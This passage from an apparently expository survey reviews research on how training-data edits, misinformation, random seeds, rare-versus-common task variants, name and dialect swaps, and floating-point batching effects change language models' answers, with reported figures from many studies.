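For exam questions, where there may be no pair of names to look for, Nadkarni and colleagues searched for documents that shared words with the question and replaced up to 1,000 per question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 90% to 48% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 81% to 51% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Guessing would give 25%. The starting figures are high because they included only questions that the models had just learned to answer. Across three sets of questions and both models, accuracy fell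 by 13 to 42 percentage points.

They also tested social bias. The models were more accurate at identifying whom a pronoun referred to when the pronoun matched the stereotype of a profession, such as "he" for a developer. The researchers then swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned these professions, and the gap in accuracy shrank for both male and female stereotypes. The original mix of pronouns therefore contributed to the bias, at least at this early stage.

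All these edits covered only 150 or 500 training steps, near the start of pretraining. Later documents might repair the damage or teach the missing fact again, and post-training might also change the answers. The experiments show that particular documents affected what a model learned at that point, but they do not measure the effect on a finished chatbot.

Skew can affect a model even when nobody adds or removes a document. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, kept the text fixed and increased the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. Common words were already single tokens, so the change mainly added rare tokens and made token frequencies more uneven. In a model with 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent the tokens, the average penalty on the rarest 20,000 words rose from 11.2 to 13.4. The penalty is logarithmic,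 so these words typically received about a ninth of their previous probability.

The average penalty over all words, which is the usual measure of pretraining, nevertheless fell from 3.18 to 3.14. The 2,500 most common words make up about three quarters of the text, so a small improvement on them outweighed a large loss on rare ones. Kim measured word prediction rather than factual accuracy, but a developer who looks only at the average could miss a similar loss on rare subjects.

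### Larger models and real misinformation

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that neither larger size nor earlier post-training protected models from the effects of training on false text. They tested eight models with up to 48 billion parameters, four of which had already been post-trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy of each model on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and another on the true versions, with 1,000 statements for each country. The copies trained on false statements gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96% to 100% of cases.

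The false fact had much less influence when the models had to use it indirectly. In a guessing game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four listed cities. A fixed rule then used the answers to pick one of eight cities. Training on the false fact increased how often the rule picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

Part of this gap comes from the game, because the rule can correct any single wrong answer, but the gap also appeared on individual questions. The smallest model chose the false capital in every direct comparison, yet when asked a single question that distinguished the two capitals, it favoured the false one only 42% of the time. Copies trained on true statements favoured the false one 27% to 29% of the time.

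A model that answered a direct question correctly could still make the wrong decision. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. Training on the false statements had moved the probabilities of the two capitals close to even without reversing their order, so a test that recorded only the preferred answer would have missed the change.

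On a broad exam-style test, one 9-billion-parameter model lost 4.4 points after training on false text. A copy trained on truthful text lost 0.3 points less, a difference within the range of chance. Most of the loss therefore came from the additional training rather than the falsehoods.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. When a model was trained on the false posts, 15 of its 36 answers to general questions about the fires included claims of arson arrests. The count was 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

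Models also repeated the misleading claim about arrests even when they no longer gave the inflated count. Training on posts with the misleading wording led models to make the claim even when the posts gave the correct count of 24. Correcting one wrong figure in a corpus may therefore leave the more important error in place.

These results suggest that the problem is not limited to tiny models. However, the false text came in concentrated doses at the end of training. In a company's pretraining corpus, it would be mixed with trillions of other tokens, and post-training would follow.

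### The same text with a different random seed

In the bushfire experiment, three training runs used the same false posts and differed only in their random seed. The resulting models produced claims of arson arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated part of the training with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order. They attribute this to the way the work was divided among many processors.

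*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of this kind of randomness. It compares ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All fifty runs used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, but the seed changed the starting weights and the order of the documents. Accuracy was similar across most runs of the same size. The only clear outliers were two runs at 410 million parameters, and the training loss had suddenly jumped in both.

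Models with similar scores often gave different answers. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each about equally often, two models with this kappa give the same answer on roughly 62% of questions, so they could have the same score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

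The disagreement is greatest on words that are rare in the training text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token distributions of five PolyPythias runs at each model size. The runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare tokens, their predictions differed more after training than before it, when every token had about the same probability. This fits the theory of singletons, but the study measured predictions of words in ordinary text, and a rare word is not always part of a rare fact.

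Larger models became more alike again late in training, while the smallest never did. This suggests that seeds may matter less in today's models, but those are far larger than 410 million parameters, and other studies at larger sizes have had mixed results. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model differed greatly in accuracy on several benchmarks, and substantial differences remained when only the starting weights changed. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the average over a set of benchmarks varied much less. Its standard deviation was at most 0.56 percentage points when the seed changed which documents went into the corpus, and about the same when the training seed changed. Averaging may explain much of the contrast, since a gain on one benchmark can cancel a loss on another.

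Results for narrower abilities are similarly uneven. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical patterns under 96 training conditions, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the cases it exceeded 0.16. The order of the text may matter somewhat more than the starting weights, according to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which used PolyPythias runs that varied only one of the two. However, that comparison measured how much different kinds of text contributed to learning and did not test the models' answers.

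Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, adds its own randomness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the fine-tuning seed and used greedy decoding. Scores varied between training runs by about twice the margin of error from the choice of test questions, which is about 3.4 percentage points for a 1,000-question test. The paper concluded that the researchers had been reporting differences between training methods that were too small for them to detect.

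Measurements of bias can also change with the random seed used in fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested models for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Some biases were almost absent after fine-tuning with one seed and much stronger after fine-tuning on the same examples with another. Averages over three seeds were more dependable.

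## Tests that change one feature of a question

Without retraining a commercial model, anyone can test it by asking two questions that differ in one respect and comparing the answers. Researchers vary a feature that should not affect the answer but takes one form far more often than another in ordinary text, such as the name on a CV or the direction in which to sort a list. If the answers differ systematically, the model is responding to that feature. The method works even when the training data is secret, but it then gives only indirect evidence about that data.

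### Common and rare versions of a task

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Moving each letter back decodes the message, and the procedure is the same for every shift. But some shifts are much better known than others. Writers often use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers.

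In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a temperature of zero, to decode the sentences. Every prompt stated the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. With every other shift, it decoded fewer than 3%.

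Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were also the most common in a large web corpus. Difficulty cannot explain the pattern, because a shift of 2 requires less counting than a shift of 3, yet GPT-4 decoded only 2% of messages with a shift of 2. Frequency explains only part of it, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which was by far the most common in the corpus.

GPT-4 showed similar gaps on other pairs of tasks:

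| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of several words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

When GPT-4 sorted numbers, its accuracy was 82% for one order and 80% for the other. Ascending and descending order appeared about equally often in the corpus. The accuracy gap for sorting words is therefore unlikely to come from a general difficulty with sorting backwards.

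McCoy and colleagues then kept the shift at 13 and varied the message. They started with ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable sentences by replacing some words with unlikely words of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled the words into nonsense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones, although each letter required the same operation.

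They explain the result with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and P(output) is how probable that message is in general. A perfect decoder would give every wrong candidate a fit of zero, so the right message's general probability would not matter, but an imperfect decoder leaves several candidates possible. Suppose the coded text fits "owl" ten times as well as "own", but "a bridge of their own" is a thousand times more probable than "a bridge of their owl". The wrong word is then a hundred times more probable than the right one.

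GPT-4 made this mistake when the researchers changed "own" to "owl" before encoding the sentence. Across similar sentences, both models restored the more familiar word more often than they decoded the unusual one. When GPT-4 could barely decode a message, it sometimes produced a well-known quotation instead, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The temperature was zero, so these answers were not drawn at random. They resemble the shortcut errors that Hu and colleagues describe, in which a common association overrides the details of the question.

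### The same ciphers with written-out reasoning

McCoy and colleagues asked for answers without intermediate steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 an example that decoded a word one letter at a time. The test words all had seven letters and two tokens, and ranged from real words such as "mariner" to strings such as "xcbrouw". Average accuracy rose to 32%, from zero for most shifts. Accuracy was still higher when the answer was more probable, at 70% for the most probable words and 26% for the least probable.

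Accuracy also fell as the number of places to count increased, as it would if every step carried some risk of error. A shift of 13 requires the most counting, since it is equally far in either direction, but GPT-4 did unusually well on it. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 was almost perfect, so it could do the arithmetic. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that its reasoning on the letter version was genuine but noisy, helped by memory and by the probability of the answer.

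Training a model to reason reduced these effects but did not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on a preview version of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. It did about equally well on the common and rare tasks in the original pairs, but a gap reappeared when the tasks were harder, for example when all the words to be sorted began with "i".

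The amount of reasoning can also differ between two versions of a question when accuracy is almost the same. The model joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9% of the time, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. A stronger model may thus answer an unfamiliar version of a task correctly but take longer.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked GPT-4o to decode messages whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet, varying how familiar both the shift and the words were. GPT-4o decoded all 25 messages in real English with a shift of 3, 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. With nonsense words, the figures were 28%, 40% and 32%, so the familiar shift of 3 no longer helped. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look in Caesar's cipher. A general bias towards real words would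 also explain the low scores on nonsense words, and with only 25 messages per condition, the differences among the nonsense scores could be due to chance.

These ciphers are probably too easy to show large gaps in accuracy for the best models of late 2026. A new test would have to use harder tasks or compare how much reasoning each version takes. The older results are still good evidence that a model can know a procedure but apply it less reliably to unfamiliar material.

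### Rare words in ordinary sentences

Rare words are a more everyday test than ciphers. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They rebuilt 67 types of pair with common, rare and very rare words, and generated 1,000 pairs of each type at each level of rarity. The very rare words occur at most about once in six million words of English.

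Seven base models were only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate with very rare words than with common ones, even though the rare words made the sentences much less probable. The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, a factor of about 13 with natural logarithms. Each model compares two sentences that both contain rare words, so this drop largely cancels out.

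The average drop was small, but it varied with the kind of grammar tested. Accuracy held up where the form of the words was enough to identify the correct sentence, as with "this" and "these", but fell more where the model needed to know something about a particular word. For example, "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" is grammatical, but "All fitters are toiled by most laymen" isn't, because "toil" doesn't take an object. A model can extend a rule to unfamiliar cases, as with arithmetic, but has to learn individual facts one by one, as with birthdays.

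*Adam's Law* (2026) claims more broadly that a prompt in common wording gets better answers than a paraphrase in rarer wording. Its theorems establish only that the model gives the common wording a higher probability, which doesn't by itself show that the answers will be better. *Embers of Autoregression* found that the probability of the input affected accuracy, but generally less than the probability of the output did. When GPT-4 was asked to encode sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for ordinary sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

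### Coin flips and random numbers

A simulated coin toss has no right answer on a single run, but heads and tails should come up equally often over many runs. Random sampling doesn't guarantee this, because any skew in the next-token distribution carries over into the results. If "heads" has a probability of 0.84, it will come up about 84% of the time.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to toss a coin 50 times in each of four languages, at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning switched off. GPT 5.1 gave heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave heads 32% of the time in English and 74% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same side at least 90% of the time in every language. A fair coin tossed 50 times would normally land on heads between 36% and 64%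 of the time, so most of these results are well outside that range.

When Zheng and colleagues asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, most models gave 3, −3, 7 and −7 too often. Claude returned a single number in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. Kimi K2.5 gave various numbers in English but only one in Chinese. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) also found that the numbers depended on the prompt's language. On average across the models, answers varied most in Japanese.

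Predictable choices do harm in some uses. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, had Gemini models act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers at a time, with instructions to give each server an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. If the patrol did this, an attack on any server would succeed 75% of the time. The models inspected some servers so rarely that an attacker who had watched them could succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

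Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10, but the samples still failed statistical tests for the requested distribution, and at the highest settings models increasingly failed to answer in the required form. Reasoning did not solve the problem either, although the models could describe the distribution correctly. They did much better when the prompt supplied a random number and they only had to convert it to the requested distribution.

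Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, used outside randomness in a method called verbalized rejection sampling. They wanted a model to output 1 with a given probability p, and 0 otherwise. In direct sampling, the model chooses the number itself. In their method, a program proposes a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, and the model decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects the proposal, the program makes another.

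Ordinary rejection sampling accepts a proposed value x with probability

A(x) = P(x) / [M · Q(x)]

where P(x) is the desired probability of x, Q(x) is the probability of proposing it, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). For p = 0.7, M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should therefore accept every 1 and about 43% of the 0s. For every 100 proposals, this yields 50 ones and about 21 zeros, and 50 out of 71 is 70%.

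Xiao and colleagues tested 101 values of p from 0 to 1, with 100 samples for each in the direct test. With Llama-3.1-70B, the share of ones differed from p by an average of about 20 percentage points under direct sampling and 6 points under the new method. Even a perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points with only 100 draws. Rewording the direct request helped less than the new method. The average error was 25 points when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, and 12 points with the best wording that stated both probabilities.

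This works even though the model still has to make a random decision, partly because many of its decisions are no longer random. In the example, it should accept every 1, and for a fair coin it should accept everything, so the program supplies all the randomness. Mistakes also have less effect. If the model accepted 60% of the zeros instead of 43%, an error of 17 points, the share of ones would fall by only 7.5 points, from 70% to 62.5%. Where possible, having the program draw the final number itself would be simpler and more accurate.

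The order of the options can also influence a choice. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", models favoured "up". When the list began with "up, down", the models favoured "left" and "right", so their preference followed positions in the list more than particular words. Gemini models also put the correct answer under C too often when they wrote multiple-choice questions, though this bias may differ from any bias in answering them. Zheng and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with shapes, Greek letters or random tags, but the choices remained uneven and often became more so.

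### Names and dialects in otherwise matching text

Tests for social bias change a feature that indicates someone's identity. Sociolinguists have long used the matched-guise method, in which people judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to language models, using pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English. They asked models to describe the person who had written each tweet.

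According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), language models made positive generalisations about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but negative judgements when only the dialect suggested the writer's race. The contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. A test that only named the group would therefore have missed the negative judgements.

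More recent dialect tests give mixed results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured the probabilities that six models assigned to different continuations of a text. All six gave standard English a higher probability than African American English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. When the models had to choose between two continuations, Phi-4 picked standard English 60% of the time after African American English, Gemma-3 picked the matching dialect 63% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to even. A preference for standard wording could lead a model to rewrite someone's language unasked, though it is not the same as rating the speaker poorly.

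The measured bias also depends on how the test presents the texts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets in the two dialects separately and in pairs, and found stronger bias in pairs. Each score was the majority result of five runs, which reduces random variation but can also hide it, since three matching results out of five count the same as five.

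The largest recent audit of names in hiring found small effects, often in the opposite direction from those in older audits. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job advertisements. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. They asked 14 models, released between 2023 and 2026, whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

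GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. A large field experiment with US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and the other six showed no significant difference after a correction for testing so many models. Most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

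Names can affect many decisions even when the overall gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but many of these differences cancelled out. Some may have nothing to do with race, because individual names have other associations and rounding differences on shared servers can change an answer even at a temperature of zero, which Gao and colleagues used.

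In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that language models estimated higher salaries for men than for women with the same qualifications. They made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models, most of them fairly old, estimated a salary while acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 1% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

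However, these versions differed in their descriptions as well as the name, with words such as "technical lead" in the male ones and "people manager" in the female ones. In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four models, the researchers varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptions. With identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. The male-coded descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

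Male versions received slightly more suggestions of managerial jobs, and differences between racial groups were less consistent across models than the gender gap. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, in which adding realistic context to a hiring task produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. The same kind of model can therefore favour women for an interview and men on pay, so an audit of one decision is weak evidence of how a model will treat people in another.

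### Data, post-training or tokenization

A paired test can show that a model responds to a feature, but researchers need to examine the model's training to find out where the response comes from. For random numbers, comparisons of models before and after post-training provide some evidence against the simple explanation that web text contains too many sevens.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every whole number from 1 to N without sampling any answers. For each number, the method multiplies together the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model stops after them. Without the stopping probability, an answer of 17 would also count as an answer of 1, since both may begin with the same token. The result is the model's own distribution before the decoder's settings affect it.

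Ansari compared base models with their post-trained versions in 15 pairs. Post-training made the distribution over numbers less even in every pair. Gemma-3-4B's base model had a nearly even distribution for numbers from 1 to 30, but its post-trained version gave 17 a probability of almost 1. Base models chose multiples of ten about as often as other numbers when the ends of the range were excluded, but post-trained models almost never chose them. The favoured number varied between models, and post-training raised the probability of 17 in ten pairs and lowered it in five.

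Other studies found effects in the same direction. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that post-trained models overused 7 and avoided repeating numbers in a sequence, as people do. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for a random digit. The base version gave no digit a probability above 14%, but the reasoning version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

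Zheng and colleagues attribute uneven choices largely to the frequency of tokens in pretraining. They tested only finished models through companies' interfaces, so they could not separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training. Ansari compared base models with post-trained ones but prompted them differently. The base models saw two worked examples before the question, while the post-trained models saw an instruction in chat format. Ansari also tested only models small enough to run on desktop computers. Post-training uses its own text and human ratings, so a skew that arises there may still come from data, though not from the web corpus.

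Both the training corpora and reinforcement learning could plausibly cause chatbots to respond differently to different dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites findings that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training corpora, partly because filters remove it. It also cites a study in which reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and tended to prefer standard English. Neither finding shows how much either source contributes to a particular chatbot's behaviour.

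Gao and colleagues suggest that newer models stopped favouring white names because of changes in post-training. The timing is consistent with this, but newer models also differ in their training text and size, and the evidence about older models comes only from GPT-3.5. Results also vary among models from the same company. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names and the larger Llama-3.3-70B had none, so size or some other difference between them must matter too.

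Tokenization is a third possibility, because rare words and names often split into more tokens than common ones. McCoy and colleagues tried to rule this out for the ciphers. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, so it had access to their letters, and the replacement words in the improbable sentences had the same number of tokens as the originals. Tests with nonsense words or unusual names do not always include such controls, and Keita and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the number of tokens in a name can change the result.

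More direct evidence requires access to the training process. Nadkarni and colleagues had that access for OLMo, and when they swapped pronouns in its training text, the model's stereotyped errors became less frequent. Only the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have the training text and intermediate versions of those models needed for a similar experiment.

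## Why the same question can get different answers with sampling switched off

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so a model with fixed weights should answer a question the same way every time. On a shared server it often doesn't, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change which of two almost equally probable tokens gets the higher probability.

### Rounding and the order of addition

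Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. With only three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 would come to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. How much an addition loses to rounding depends on the running total, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c).

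Horace He gives an extreme example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change a number as large as 10²⁰, so it is lost to rounding. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. He also added eight numbers whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results. All were within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero, so the errors are usually tiny.

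Rounding errors are larger in the number formats that language models use. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one. Of the 16-bit formats, FP16 keeps 10 and BF16 keeps 7. BF16 is common because it saves memory and can still represent very large numbers, but it is accurate to only two or three decimal digits, so it rounds 1.00012 to 1.

A model adds up thousands of products in each layer. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, found that graphics processors (GPUs) do most of this arithmetic in 32-bit precision (FP32), even when the model nominally runs in 16-bit precision (BF16). Most of the error arises when the program stores a result in 16 bits before the next step. To check this, they ran a model in FP32 and cut off digits only between steps. Fewer answers changed when they kept more digits.

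### From a near-tie to a different text

Suppose the leading token has a score of z₁ and the runner-up has a score of z₂. If rounding changes these scores by d₁ and d₂, the runner-up overtakes when

d₂ − d₁ > z₁ − z₂

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this condition to the whole vocabulary. Small errors occur at every step, but they can change which token is chosen only where the gap on the right-hand side is also small.

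Du and colleagues ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 maths problems in both BF16 and FP16. The texts differed on 59 problems. In 30 of those, the two leading tokens had exactly the same score in BF16 at the point where the texts split. On the problems where the texts agreed, the median gap between the two leading scores at comparable points was about 5.9. Exact ties are common in BF16 because it stores so few digits. Between 16 and 32 it can store only multiples of 0.125, so scores of 20.03 and 20.06 both become 20.

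*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of a reasoning model diverging at a near-tie between two words. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Both runs used greedy decoding, so each chose its most probable word, and their reasoning differed from then on.

### Random timing or server load

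A program that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so the order must change between runs for rounding to change the answer.

The usual explanation is timing. A GPU has many cores working in parallel, and if each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of these parallel threads, though their experiment does not test that.

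Thinking Machines Lab argues against the explanation that answers vary because GPU cores finish their work in a different order each time. Some GPU programs do add results in the order they arrive, but running a language model normally uses none of them. The lab tested the explanation by multiplying the same two large BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. Every result was identical to the last bit, even though the GPU was rounding numbers and using many cores.

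In a second test, he multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplied only the first row by that same matrix. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the first row's result, yet the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The size is misleading, because the example adds huge positive and negative products that nearly cancel, which exposes the rounding errors. But the difference is the same each time the test runs, so random timing cannot be the cause.

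The cause is the number of rows, which determines how the GPU adds up each one. When there are many rows, the GPU can give whole rows to individual cores, and each core adds up its row from start to finish. With only a few rows, this would leave most cores idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and then combines the subtotals. Each method always adds in the same order, but that order differs between the two methods.

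A server normally processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A change in batch size changes the order in which numbers are added, which sometimes changes the answer. Such a server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which other requests are processed with it. The server as a whole may be deterministic, in that the same set of requests would always produce the same answers, but it looks random to an individual user, who cannot see or control the other requests.

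Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested this on a model with half a billion parameters. They fed it fixed texts and recorded which token it ranked first at 32,640 points. No choice changed when they processed each text alone twice, but 62 choices (0.19%) changed when they processed the texts in batches of 32. All 62 were among the 4% of choices where the two highest scores had differed by less than 0.05.

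They then compared number formats on one GPU. Batching changed 320 choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The typical disturbance was about eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected, because BF16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

The effect also depended on the length of the text. In BF16, batching changed the gap at more than half of the points in texts of 256 tokens, but at none in texts of 512 tokens. Someone who tested only the longer texts would conclude that batching made no difference. On Apple's chips, the same operation gave identical results with and without batching. Results therefore depend on the batch because of how engineers write the software, not because rounding makes it unavoidable.

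Like batch size, prefix caching can change the order of calculations. With prefix caching, the server reuses stored calculations for the beginning of a text it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests that sent requests to a server one at a time. With caching off, repeated runs across ten configurations reproduced all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities exactly. Compared with recalculating everything, turning caching on changed what an agent did in 36% to 91% of 80 multi-step tasks, depending on the configuration.

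Server load cannot explain these changes, because no request shared a batch. Random timing is also an unlikely cause, because the output repeated exactly whenever the researchers restored the cache to the same state. They suspect that reusing stored results changes how many tokens the GPU processes at once, and therefore the order of the sums, but they did not inspect the GPU programs to confirm this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which caching changed the text in 52% of cases for Qwen3-8B, 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that the number of GPUs sharing a model can also affect the output.

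The load explanation therefore fits the evidence much better than random timing, but load is only one of the things that can change how a server divides up the work. Each way of dividing it gives a repeatable result, but users cannot see which one the server has chosen. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, part of the documentation for a widely used serving program, calls varying batch sizes the main source of the problem. All these tests used models that researchers could run themselves. Outsiders cannot observe the batches, caches and chips behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they can't tell how much each contributes to differences in those systems' answers.

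Some models don't let users set the temperature. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, lists its results for these models under temperature zero, marked with an asterisk, although the models ran at their default setting. Any variation in those results may come from ordinary sampling.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different versions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

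All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight answers make up at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72.

He then replaced the relevant GPU programs with batch-invariant ones, which slowed generation, and all 1,000 answers were the same. This is the strongest evidence for the load explanation, because changing only the suspected cause removed the whole effect. The experiment counted different texts rather than errors, so it does not show that the model had been unreliable about Feynman's life. Both continuations at the first split were correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

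### Why one test varied by 9 points and another by 1

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in BF16, FP16 and FP32. AIME'24 is a set of 30 difficult problems from a US mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 competition problems. The figures below are standard deviations of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

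| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

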